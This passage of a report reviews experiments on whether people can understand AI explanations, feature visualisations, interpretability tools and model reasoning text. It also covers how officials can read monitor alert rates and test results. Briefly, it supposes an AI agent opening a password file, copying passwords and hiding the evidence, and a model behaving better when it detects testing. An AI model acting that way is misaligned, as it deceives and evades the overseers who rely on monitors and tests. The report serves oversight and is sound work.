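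*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, using nearly 1,000 participants and four methods of explaining how a model classifies images. Two of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other two match parts of the picture to prototypes, which are small patches from the training images that the model treats as typical of a class.

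In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. People who see one answer with reasons tend to look for ways the reasons fit.

In the main task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues report that participants chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, their accuracy was 20%.

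To make people rely on the explanations, Kim and colleagues left out the names of the predicted classes and used many pictures of bird species that only a birdwatcher could tell apart. In practice, a user who sees a sparrow labeled "heron" can spot the error without a saliency map. The 40% therefore measures what the explanations contribute by themselves, and people with other clues would catch more errors.

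One of the prototype methods uses a tree with 511 decision points and up to 10 steps for each picture. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so people in the experiment judged only the last two steps. They would presumably have done worse with the full explanation.

Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations. They would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. Some may have valued explanations for other reasons, such as being able to contest a decision. But a board that chose the model with explanations to catch more errors would be accepting a less accurate model in exchange for explanations that give little help in finding errors.

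### Whether expertise protects against misreading

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested data scientists, who work with displays like these, using two widely used tools. One displays a generalised additive model (GAM), whose prediction is the sum of separate curves, one for each input, that a reader can inspect. The other, SHAP, produces feature attributions for the predictions of a more complicated model.

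In the smaller of their two studies, Kaur and colleagues had 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the tools to examine a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, for instance, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as analysts often do when values are missing. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, and the display showed a spike there.

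Only 4 of the 11 expressed suspicion about the spike. One wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or doubt, but the data scientists still noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise. They rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available, and reasoned that the makers must have got something right.

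The larger study surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw scrambled displays that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did. But they found the explanations just as reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model equally ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

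When asked what the score on each display's axis represented, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants described it accurately, depending on the display. About half did not understand it at all, and many of the others just repeated the label.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the displays more accurately, had less confidence in the model and were less willing to deploy it. Some of these correlations were weak (−0.27 between experience and confidence in the model), and Kaur and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. But one participant with four years' experience saw no problems in a scrambled display, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age.

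The survey included no non-specialists, so it cannot show how much better a data scientist would do than a minister. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* offers a rough comparison. Participants with a background in science or engineering did slightly better than the others on the four questions about stated information (2.74 correct against 2.46), but were not clearly better at recognising what the explanations left open. General education helped a little with both. An engineer on a board committee might therefore correct a colleague's misreading of a chart and still share the colleague's mistaken conclusion. However, hardly anyone in that sample knew much about machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about specialists.

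Survey participants with the GAM display read it more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the display was scrambled. This complicates the idea that easy displays mislead. The two results may be compatible, because readers can notice something absurd in a scrambled chart, whereas a chart that only omits the direction of an effect contains nothing absurd to notice.

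Decision-makers often get such displays second-hand, through a specialist's recommendation. When Kaur and colleagues asked participants how they would persuade a customer to adopt the model, some said they would simply ask the customer to trust their judgement. In most cases they based their view of the model on intuition and past experience, with little scrutiny of the explanations.

### Explanations that developers write for other people

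Rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act rest on the assumption that providers will know how to make their systems understandable when told to. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this assumption on 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some work, internship or research experience as a data scientist, so they resembled many early-career developers.

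The students had to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The device grades a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Each student had about eight hours to write general information about the device, as in a handbook, and an explanation of a single diagnosis that a patient might take home.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy at random. The short version was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* calling for clear, accessible documentation in plain language. The long version added specific requirements, including that students describe the system's limits, explain how to report harm, provide evidence that the documentation worked, and write for untrained users at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. Each version gave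 one of two purposes (to preserve people's dignity or to help humans and AI work together) or none. Students assessed their own compliance, and their grades did not depend on it.

The second experiment took place in the next semester. All 70 students received the long version, with nurses or volunteers named as the readers of the handbook and patients as the readers of the handout. This time, compliance counted towards their grades.

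Nahar and colleagues checked each student's work against nine of the policy's requirements, using a standard formula for reading level, and then looked for four common kinds of failure. They had interviewed clinicians, patients and regulators beforehand. Two of the researchers independently rated a sample of 40 explanations and agreed closely. But no nurse or patient tried to use the explanations, so the conclusion that patients would not understand them is an informed prediction. The researchers accept that they may judge more harshly than an average reader would.

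The length and purpose of the policy made almost no difference. Students mainly explained what they found familiar. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of a diagnosis included a picture of the eye with regions highlighted by a standard tool, often without explaining how to read it. The researchers judged that 88% of all the work required knowledge of machine learning to understand. One student printed the contributions of the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another's chart attributed the diagnosis to quantities with names like "image_embedding_973". Among the explanations for patients, 22% relied on unexplained medical terms. In 66% of the work, students ignored how people would use the device, for example by not telling patients what to do next.

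Grading made students comply more, but mostly superficially. More of them described the device's limits, for example, but only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm, and 20% stated which personal data the device had used. Only four explanations for patients met the required reading level. Of the four kinds of failure, only ignoring the wider context clearly became less common, probably because even superficial compliance required students to think about harms and how to report them.

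The two experiments can't be compared cleanly, because the students were different and the second group also knew who their readers were. However, Nahar and colleagues dropped one requirement from the second experiment, to name the organisation responsible for the system, and compliance with that requirement did not improve. This suggests that grading caused the rise in compliance with the others.

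Nahar and colleagues think the policy did so little because the students could not see the explanations as a patient or nurse would. The policy told them what the result should be like but not how to achieve it, such as by interviewing a nurse or trying out a draft on a patient. Many also claimed to have complied when they plainly had not, so they did not notice the problem when assessing their own work. They did recognise that they struggled to write simply, but some saw this as a language problem or a distraction from engineering.

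The course may have contributed, because its training on explanations concentrated on technical tools and students used what they had just learned. A medical device company would also have clinicians to ask. The experiment tested a policy given to developers without much help, so it is not evidence that a policy backed by training and testing would also fail.

A few students wrote handouts a patient could use. One said that the scan showed a serious condition, described the abnormal growth of blood vessels and the risk of blindness, and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Clinicians who had spoken to Nahar and colleagues would have included far less than even the best handouts did. By the norms of clinical communication, a patient needs the result, the next step and somewhere to call with questions, but not the highlighted picture of the eye.

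## Experiments on model internals and written reasoning

Specialists look inside a model to make causal claims, such as that one unit makes it recognise dogs or that one internal state changes its answer. A regulator who relies on such a claim expects it to predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Researchers have tested whether people can draw correct causal conclusions from pictures of what a unit responds to and from a language model's reasoning text. They have also tested what non-experts learn by running the logit lens and activation patching themselves.

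### Pictures of what a unit responds to

An image model contains thousands of units. Each one computes a number, called its activation, which is high when the image contains whatever the unit responds to. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that strongly activates one unit. To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. Without constraints, the result usually still looks like noise, so developers add some that favour more natural-looking images. The finished picture therefore reflects these constraints as well as the unit.

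Photographs that strongly activate the unit are a simpler alternative, but things in photographs tend to occur together. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs will also show dogs' faces, and a viewer can't easily tell which one the unit is responding to. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that a synthetic image can isolate the cause.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how well synthetic images and photographs show people what activates a unit in a neural network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Ten people who knew this type of model were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without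 either, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on questions they got right, about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people, who were told only that a computer program had "favorite images". The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no clear difference. Both groups did better with photographs. An experiment with 23 people could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result is plausible because the task mostly involves spotting visual similarities, and knowing how a network works hardly helps with that.

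Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Participants could also choose correctly without knowing what activates the unit. Someone who thinks the eye unit responds to whole faces will usually still choose the right photograph.

To test causal understanding, some of the same researchers asked people to predict the effect of an intervention (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. The researchers had placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants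 had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, they should choose the copy that leaves the eyes visible.

The main experiment had 250 crowdworkers in five groups of 50. The group that saw no reference images chose correctly 60% of the time, because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. The group that saw synthetic images scored 67% (68% in the paper's abstract), and the groups that saw photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images scored 66% to 67%. The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did, which is evidence against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes.

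Even the 67% is only 4 points above the 63% that a participant would get by always choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer area, without looking at any reference images. Two researchers who had designed the task also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so inattention does not explain the low scores. Perhaps larger or differently shaped patches would have covered the relevant feature more precisely and made the answers clearer.

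Performance varied a lot between units. People did well with a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and worse than chance with another that responded most to images with nothing obvious in common. A specialist who shows a board the clearest example may therefore give too favourable an impression of the other units. When Borowski and colleagues tested a version of this concern, people did only slightly better with units chosen for their clarity than with random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

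Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to improve feature visualisations in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and people recognise objects mainly from the positions. Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which prevents the fine-grained noise that spoils visualisations of newer networks.

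Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a version of the covered-photograph task with three networks. Some participants saw MACO images, with or without a mask that hid unimportant areas. Others saw images made with the older method that Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues had tested, and a control group saw none. Compared with no images, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 2.5 without the mask and 2 with it. Someone who would score 60% with no images would therefore score about 79% with unmasked MACO images and 75% with masked ones.

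Images from the older method multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would take the same person from 60% to 66%. Fel and colleagues conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper networks, because this gain could be due to chance. But the gain is almost the same size as the one Zimmermann and colleagues found, so the two studies' results are consistent.

MACO's advantage may not extend to the units that specialists most need to explain. All the units in this experiment came from the networks' final layer, where each stands for a named class such as peacock or broccoli. A participant who recognised a peacock in the pictures only had to choose the copy in which the peacock was still visible. Units in the middle of a network often have no such name. In a pilot, people without any images scored 83%, often because one of the squares covered only background, so Fel and colleagues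 moved the squares. The benefit therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were.

### Running the tools on a language model

Lincroft and colleagues let non-experts use interpretability tools themselves, rather than showing them pictures of units supplied by a specialist. The tools were the logit lens, which shows a language model's intermediate states as words, and activation patching, which tests whether a state affects the answer.

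Thirteen philosophy graduate students without a background in machine learning research attended an initial workshop. They used the logit lens through a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and then explored their own questions. Ten were barely or not at all familiar with heatmaps, the usual format for the results, and they struggled to connect the grid with the model. They were also confused to learn that a model predicts a next word at every point in its input, not only at the end.

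Of the ten students who completed the exercise, nine found something that looked interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear inside the model. The student typed a series of pairs, such as king and queen or actor and actress, and ended with "pilot". In several intermediate layers "steward" ranked high, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't see how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour from such results.

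The students found single prompts easy to write but had trouble designing a series that could support a general claim. One student produced more graphs than they could read. Several asked for a way to test whether the model uses a word that the lens reveals. Patching does this, but nobody had taught them the technique. They apparently understood that the lens alone could not answer the question.

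Participants found it harder to say how far they trusted the method. Several had no opinion, or based their trust on conversations with the workshop leaders rather than on the results. Ministers are likely to do the same with the specialists who brief them. Technical detail could also persuade ministers without informing them. Weisberg and colleagues reported in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. Irrelevant detail about a model's layers might have the same effect, but Lincroft and colleagues did not test this.

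The students who began the workshop most confident that they could explain how language models produce text ended it less confident. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic, since they were also making competent observations. This may be right, but people who begin near the top of a scale also have more room to fall, and 13 students are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

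The researchers then built PatchLens, which replaces the code with a grid that users can click and drag. Ten more philosophy students tried an early version, and the nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. Two students lost confidence in the tool after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The researchers corrected the problem, but it shows how a trivial error can look like a finding about the model.

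### The PatchLens trial

For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in how generative AI works. Most used generative AI tools several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular browser tool that shows the components of GPT-2, a small language model, as it processes text. Afterwards, everyone took the same 13-question test, with four options per question.

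| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Prompts that were not among the tool's examples | 211 | 27 |

PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The results are therefore compatible both with no difference and with a Transformer Explainer lead of almost three questions, about a fifth of the test. With 61 participants, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more.

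The trial makes it unlikely that PatchLens is better by more than about a third of a question, at least on this test, but it doesn't show that the tools taught equally well. To show that, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, perhaps half a question, and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. This interval extends far beyond it on one side.

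Several details make the gap harder to interpret. One question used the word "weights", the adjustable numbers inside a model, which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. It shrinks to 0.54 out of 13 if the analysis includes six people the researchers excluded, mostly for resubmitting the screening survey until they qualified. People in the Transformer Explainer group also started with more interest in AI. Because nobody took the test before using a tool, the scores don't measure how much either group learned.

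A bigger limitation for decision-makers is that Lincroft and colleagues asked only about things that either tool could teach, such as how a chatbot produces a reply and what text it takes as input. They did not ask what a logit lens reading or a patch establishes. A participant could have finished the trial believing that a word at the top of a logit lens reading must be one the model uses, without losing any marks. The trial therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether hands-on use prevents over-interpretation.

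Two of the questions concern evidence that an official might see. One was whether a model's statement that it is "99% sure" is any evidence of how likely it is to be right. The other was whether a model's explanation of an earlier answer is a record of how it reached that answer. In both cases the model has only generated more text. This topic was among the three on which PatchLens users scored lowest, although they had just spent the session watching a model generate text.

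People's ratings of their own understanding were more informative here than in some of the earlier studies. Those who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.44 among PatchLens users and 0.52 in the other group. They rated themselves straight after the test, which may have helped them judge. But fifteen of the 61 gave the same rating for all nine topics, and it is unclear whether the others could tell which topics they understood. An official's rating might therefore help a trainer identify who needs help, but not on which topics.

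The PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher than the other group did but scored slightly lower, though both differences could be due to chance. Lincroft and colleagues also found that PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one for the other group. This comparison treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as equal to 50% correct. The researchers acknowledge that this conversion is only a convenience for display, so the figures cannot show that either group was overconfident.

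PatchLens users found their tool less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users found theirs. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated its mental demand below 7, compared with 2 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The other three measures of people's experience showed no clear difference. Lower effort is an advantage if people learn as much, but the test could not establish whether they did.

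The participants' comments suggest why the effort differed. About 10% of PatchLens users complained of jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of the other group. PatchLens users more often had trouble operating the controls, and Lincroft and colleagues conclude that their tool moved the difficulty from the material to the interface. But 38% of PatchLens users also had trouble understanding what the rows, cells or values in the display meant, compared with 24% of the others. A decision-maker with that problem is having trouble understanding the evidence itself. These percentages are rough, because the two researchers who classified the comments often disagreed before settling on a shared version.

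The groups differed most in what people chose to try. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and 26 of the 27 new prompts in the Transformer Explainer group only added words to that sentence. PatchLens users mostly kept the form of a question from the tutorial and changed its content. To show that a model has no access to anything outside its prompt, the tutorial used the example of a favourite colour the model had supposedly been told earlier. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite pet and with a mother's name.

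This suggests that an easy way to help officials question a specialist's tool is to give them a few question templates to adapt. For instance, a regulator could learn to ask for the same patch on ten other pairs of landmarks. The trial showed only that people will reuse such templates. It didn't test whether they draw the right conclusions from the results.

### Lessons about how language models work

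Lincroft and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of interactive and static lessons, which had conflicting results. In a study that Cho and colleagues presented at the CHI 2026 conference, users of Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read a blog post or watched a video, and also reported understanding more.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave people an interactive lesson, a static PDF of the same material or no lesson. Each person studied one of four topics. Interaction improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. On large language models, scores fell in every group. The interactive lesson on this topic let people hide a word in a sentence and see a model's suggestions for it.

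Zhao and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of language models is harder to learn because it does not fit a concrete framework, and that learners need more guidance, such as worked examples. Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the problem was how the lesson represented the model. Neither account explains why scores also fell among people who had no lesson. Perhaps the second test was harder or people had stopped trying, in which case the result is weak evidence about either type of lesson.

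It is also uncertain whether knowing how a model works improves people's later decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limits did not make people less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore correct ones more often. But in a study by Clerc and colleagues (2026), students judged a model's responses more accurately after a two-hour workshop. A board that sends its directors on a course about language models should probably test them afterwards, using some cases where the model's advice is good and some where it is bad.

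### Following a model's written reasoning

Reasoning text can be read without a special display, and anyone who reads it will form an idea of how one step led to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether that idea matches how the model uses the text.

They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school mathematics problems, and divided each reasoning text into sentences. To find out whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else up to the later one, and had the model write the next sentence again. In symbols, let M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) be the sentence that model M writes after question q and the sentences s₁ to sₜ₋₁. Sentence c influences sentence t if

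M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The program always chose the most probable next token, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only clear cases of change or no change, and checked 200 of these judgements by hand without finding a mistake.

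Participants saw a problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence. From four earlier sentences, they had to choose the only one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence that would replace the target. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. One option restates the whole problem, but the correct answer is the sentence in which the model says it will "break this down step by step".

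Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 of these questions each, and the best performers earned a bonus. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People with scientific or technical degrees did no better than others, and neither did those who used AI more often. Participants took an average of 52 seconds per question, but taking longer didn't help.

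Agreement between participants was also a poor guide to the right answer. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 questions, and that answer was right on ten (40%). (Levy and colleagues give 42% in their abstract, but this is not a possible share of 25 questions.) Chance alone would produce about six right answers on average, and ten or more about 7% of the time. If the members of a committee all read a reasoning text in the same way, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they are right.

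The average combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 38% on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21%, which is below chance, on text from Qwen-3. Correcting these scores for guessing puts them on the same scale as the other results, where 0% means no better than guessing.

| Task | Options | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match photographs to a unit, with synthetic images (experts) | 2 | 82% | 64% |
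| Match photographs to a unit, with other photographs (experts) | 2 | 92% | 84% |
| Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, no images | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, synthetic images | 2 | 67% | 34% |
| Answer questions about chatbots after using PatchLens | 4 | 57% | 43% |
| Answer questions about chatbots after using Transformer Explainer | 4 | 67% | 55% |
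| Predict the effect of deleting a sentence, both models | 4 | 29% | 5% |
| Predict the effect of deleting a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Predict the effect of deleting a sentence, Qwen-3 | 4 | 21% | −5% |

People did worst at predicting the effect of a change, the ability that causal claims require. People who saw no images still reached more than half of the 34% score for synthetic images. The negative score for Qwen-3 suggests that something in its text drew people towards the wrong sentences. However, the tasks differed in difficulty and participants, so the table can't show how much harder one type of output is to understand than another.

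### Whether deletion is a fair standard

The low scores for reasoning text are meaningful only if the standard behind them is sound. Deleting one sentence can miss a real dependence when the same information appears twice. For example, the 60 metres appears both in James's problem and in the sentence that restates it. The model may well have drawn on both, but it could still get the figure from the problem after that sentence is deleted.

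Deletion can also produce a change for an uninteresting reason. In another problem, Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and the target sentence is a question about whether she loses her progress. Most participants chose the sentence that describes the restart. The correct answer was a sentence stating a plan to divide the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model wrote a very similar one in its place, so the question about Carla's progress might just have come a little later.

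Levy and colleagues knew of an extreme form of this problem. They never tested the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write it again. This precaution was sensible, but it excluded the sentence that a reader would most expect the target to depend on.

Careful reading would not always have led participants to the right answer. In one problem, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants chose the sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The text repeats this fact just before the target, so a reader could have worked out that deleting the earlier copy would make no difference. But the figure of 20 sheep in the correct answer also appears more than once, so a reader who ruled out every repeated fact would have rejected the right sentence too.

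One example supports the researchers more strongly. After calculating the price of 16 glasses, a model wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation of the discount. But when the researchers deleted the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see", the model stated the total without first writing the question. The calculation does not depend on those words, yet they affected whether the model checked its work. A supervisor who took the question as a sign that the model had detected a possible problem with the discount would have been wrong.

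The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't predict how a model's text will change when someone removes a sentence. Participants knew this was the task and had a hint, but still did little better than guessing. The experiment is much weaker evidence that readers misunderstand which facts an answer rests on. Levy and colleagues call the ability to identify these dependencies a necessary condition for understanding the model's process, but that is only true if deleting sentences identifies the dependencies correctly.

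A test closer to what most readers care about would change the content of a sentence, for example by giving Seattle 30 sheep, and have people predict whether the model's final answer would change. People might do much better at that, or they might do badly, since the model could take the correct number from the problem and ignore the altered sentence. The problems were so easy that the models solved all of them, and the models may have needed their reasoning text less than they would for harder work. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other subjects but tested only school mathematics.

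Suppose an AI agent writes that it has permission to open a file of passwords, and then opens it. A staff member on night duty may infer that the agent wouldn't have opened the file without that belief. The text doesn't establish this, so correcting only the agent's belief about its permissions might not prevent the behavior. If the agent instead writes that it intends to copy the passwords and hide the evidence, the staff member has good reason to stop it, even without knowing which sentence led to which.

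## Experiments on reading rates, probabilities and uncertainty

The person on duty often receives an alert as a score, with no reasoning text. To judge how much to trust it, they have to combine several rates, which most people do badly. Psychologists have studied this difficulty for decades, mainly with medical tests. Far fewer experiments use figures about AI systems.

### What one alert is worth

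Suppose a company runs an AI agent 100,000 times and 20 of the runs involve misconduct, such as copying passwords. (All figures here are invented.) The company's monitor flags 95% of the runs with misconduct and 1% of the rest. A flagged run then has a less than 2% chance of involving misconduct, though it is easy to mistake the 95% for that chance.

The facts behind this answer can be presented as conditional probabilities or as natural frequencies. Conditional probabilities give the chance of one thing if another is true. Natural frequencies start with one group of cases and count how many fall into each category.

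| Fact | Conditional probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.02% of runs involve misconduct | 20 of 100,000 runs involve misconduct |
| Cases caught | If a run involves misconduct, the chance of an alert is 95% | 19 of those 20 runs raise an alert |
| False alarms | If a run is harmless, the chance of an alert is 1% | About 1,000 of the other 99,980 runs raise an alert |
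| Alerts that are real | The reader has to calculate this | 19 of about 1,019 alerts |

With conditional probabilities, the reader needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from a piece of evidence to its likely cause. If M stands for misconduct and A for an alert,

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

= (0.95 × 0.0002) / (0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.9998) ≈ 0.019

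With natural frequencies, the reader only has to add 19 and 1,000. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to account for it.

The monitor is still useful. An alert raises the chance of misconduct from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 54, and the 98,981 runs without an alert contain only one case. Reducing false alarms would help the person on duty more than catching the remaining case. A monitor that caught all 20 cases would still be right in only 20 of 1,020 alerts. If the company instead cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, 19 of 119 alerts would be real, or 16%. If a second monitor with the original rates checked every alert from the first, about 28 alerts would remain, 18 of them real. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is probably false if they look for the same patterns.

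### What no failures in 300 tests allows

Test results need a similar calculation. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

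A result with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. Testers would need about 15,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate as low as the 20 in 100,000 in the alert example.

If a test has a 5% chance of a clean result when the failure rate is 1%, it is easy to misread that 5% as the chance that the failure rate is above 1% given a clean result. Reading a monitor's 95% catch rate as the chance that an alert is real is the same mistake.

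The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of 10 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, there are in effect only 10 tests, and the upper limit rises to 26%. Running more tests would not make the limit reliable if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than in real use.

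### Whether counts help

The best evidence on natural frequencies comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) analysed 90 effects from 30 papers and found that people on average solved these problems better with natural frequencies than with conditional probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the average success rates from the meta-analysis as 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

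Weber and colleagues investigated why so many people fail. One of their examples is structured much like the alert problem. Of 100,000 people, 10 are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the others, so the chance that someone with needle pricks is addicted is 10 in 200, or 5%. Many participants given counts like these converted them to percentages and then attempted the harder calculation. The researchers suggest that participants had learned at school to do statistics with probabilities, and that some may have felt that plain counts were not proper mathematics.

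The benefit also varies with the problem and the reader. McDowell and Jacobs found a smaller difference when both formats came with a picture, and when the problem supplied only the figures needed for the answer. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Natural frequencies may therefore be least useful to officials who struggle with numbers.

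Managers resemble this report's readers more than students do. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, they gave the right answer in 87 of 442 cases (20%) when given percentages and in 170 of 438 (39%) when given natural frequencies. Both rates were higher than the meta-analysis averages, perhaps because the tasks differed, but most answers were still wrong.

In all these experiments, people had to work out the final figure themselves, but a dashboard could simply print it. A company that investigates its alerts can count how many were real and report "19 of the last 1,019" without knowing the base rate, though it would still not know how many cases the monitor had missed. Reading a printed count is surely easier than deriving one, so the 24% figure probably underestimates how well people would read a well-designed alert. It is a better guide to how well they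 would understand a system card that gives only a monitor's catch rate and false-positive rate.

Format can also change how accurate people think a test is. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 participants saw test statistics both as natural frequencies and as odds with a likelihood ratio. For the monitor above, the likelihood ratio is 95, because an alert is 95 times as likely for a run with misconduct as for a harmless one. Participants found natural frequencies much easier to understand (a median rating of 19, against −15 for odds), but thought the test was more accurate when they saw the odds (8, against −12). A board may therefore think better of a monitor when told "95 times as likely" than when told "19 of 1,019 alerts", though both descriptions are true.

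How a count is written affects how large the risk seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people perceived a chance of dying as higher when it was given as a frequency rather than a percentage, and when the frequency was out of 1,000 rather than 100. The "1 in x" form made risks seem larger still. Readers may rank risks wrongly if one row of a dashboard shows failures per 100 runs and the next shows them per 1,000, so it seems sensible to use the same denominator throughout.

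### Icon arrays and other pictures

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, usually 100 or 1,000, with some in a different colour to show how many people or cases an outcome affects. Like natural frequencies, it displays the whole group as well as the affected part.

Icon arrays generally help people more than plain-text numbers do, but so do other charts. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review of risk communication with patients, which found that icon arrays and bar graphs both improved accuracy and comprehension and that neither was clearly better. Results from individual studies differ. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* describes a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding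 Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, participants preferred an array of 100 human figures to the other formats and read it correctly most often.

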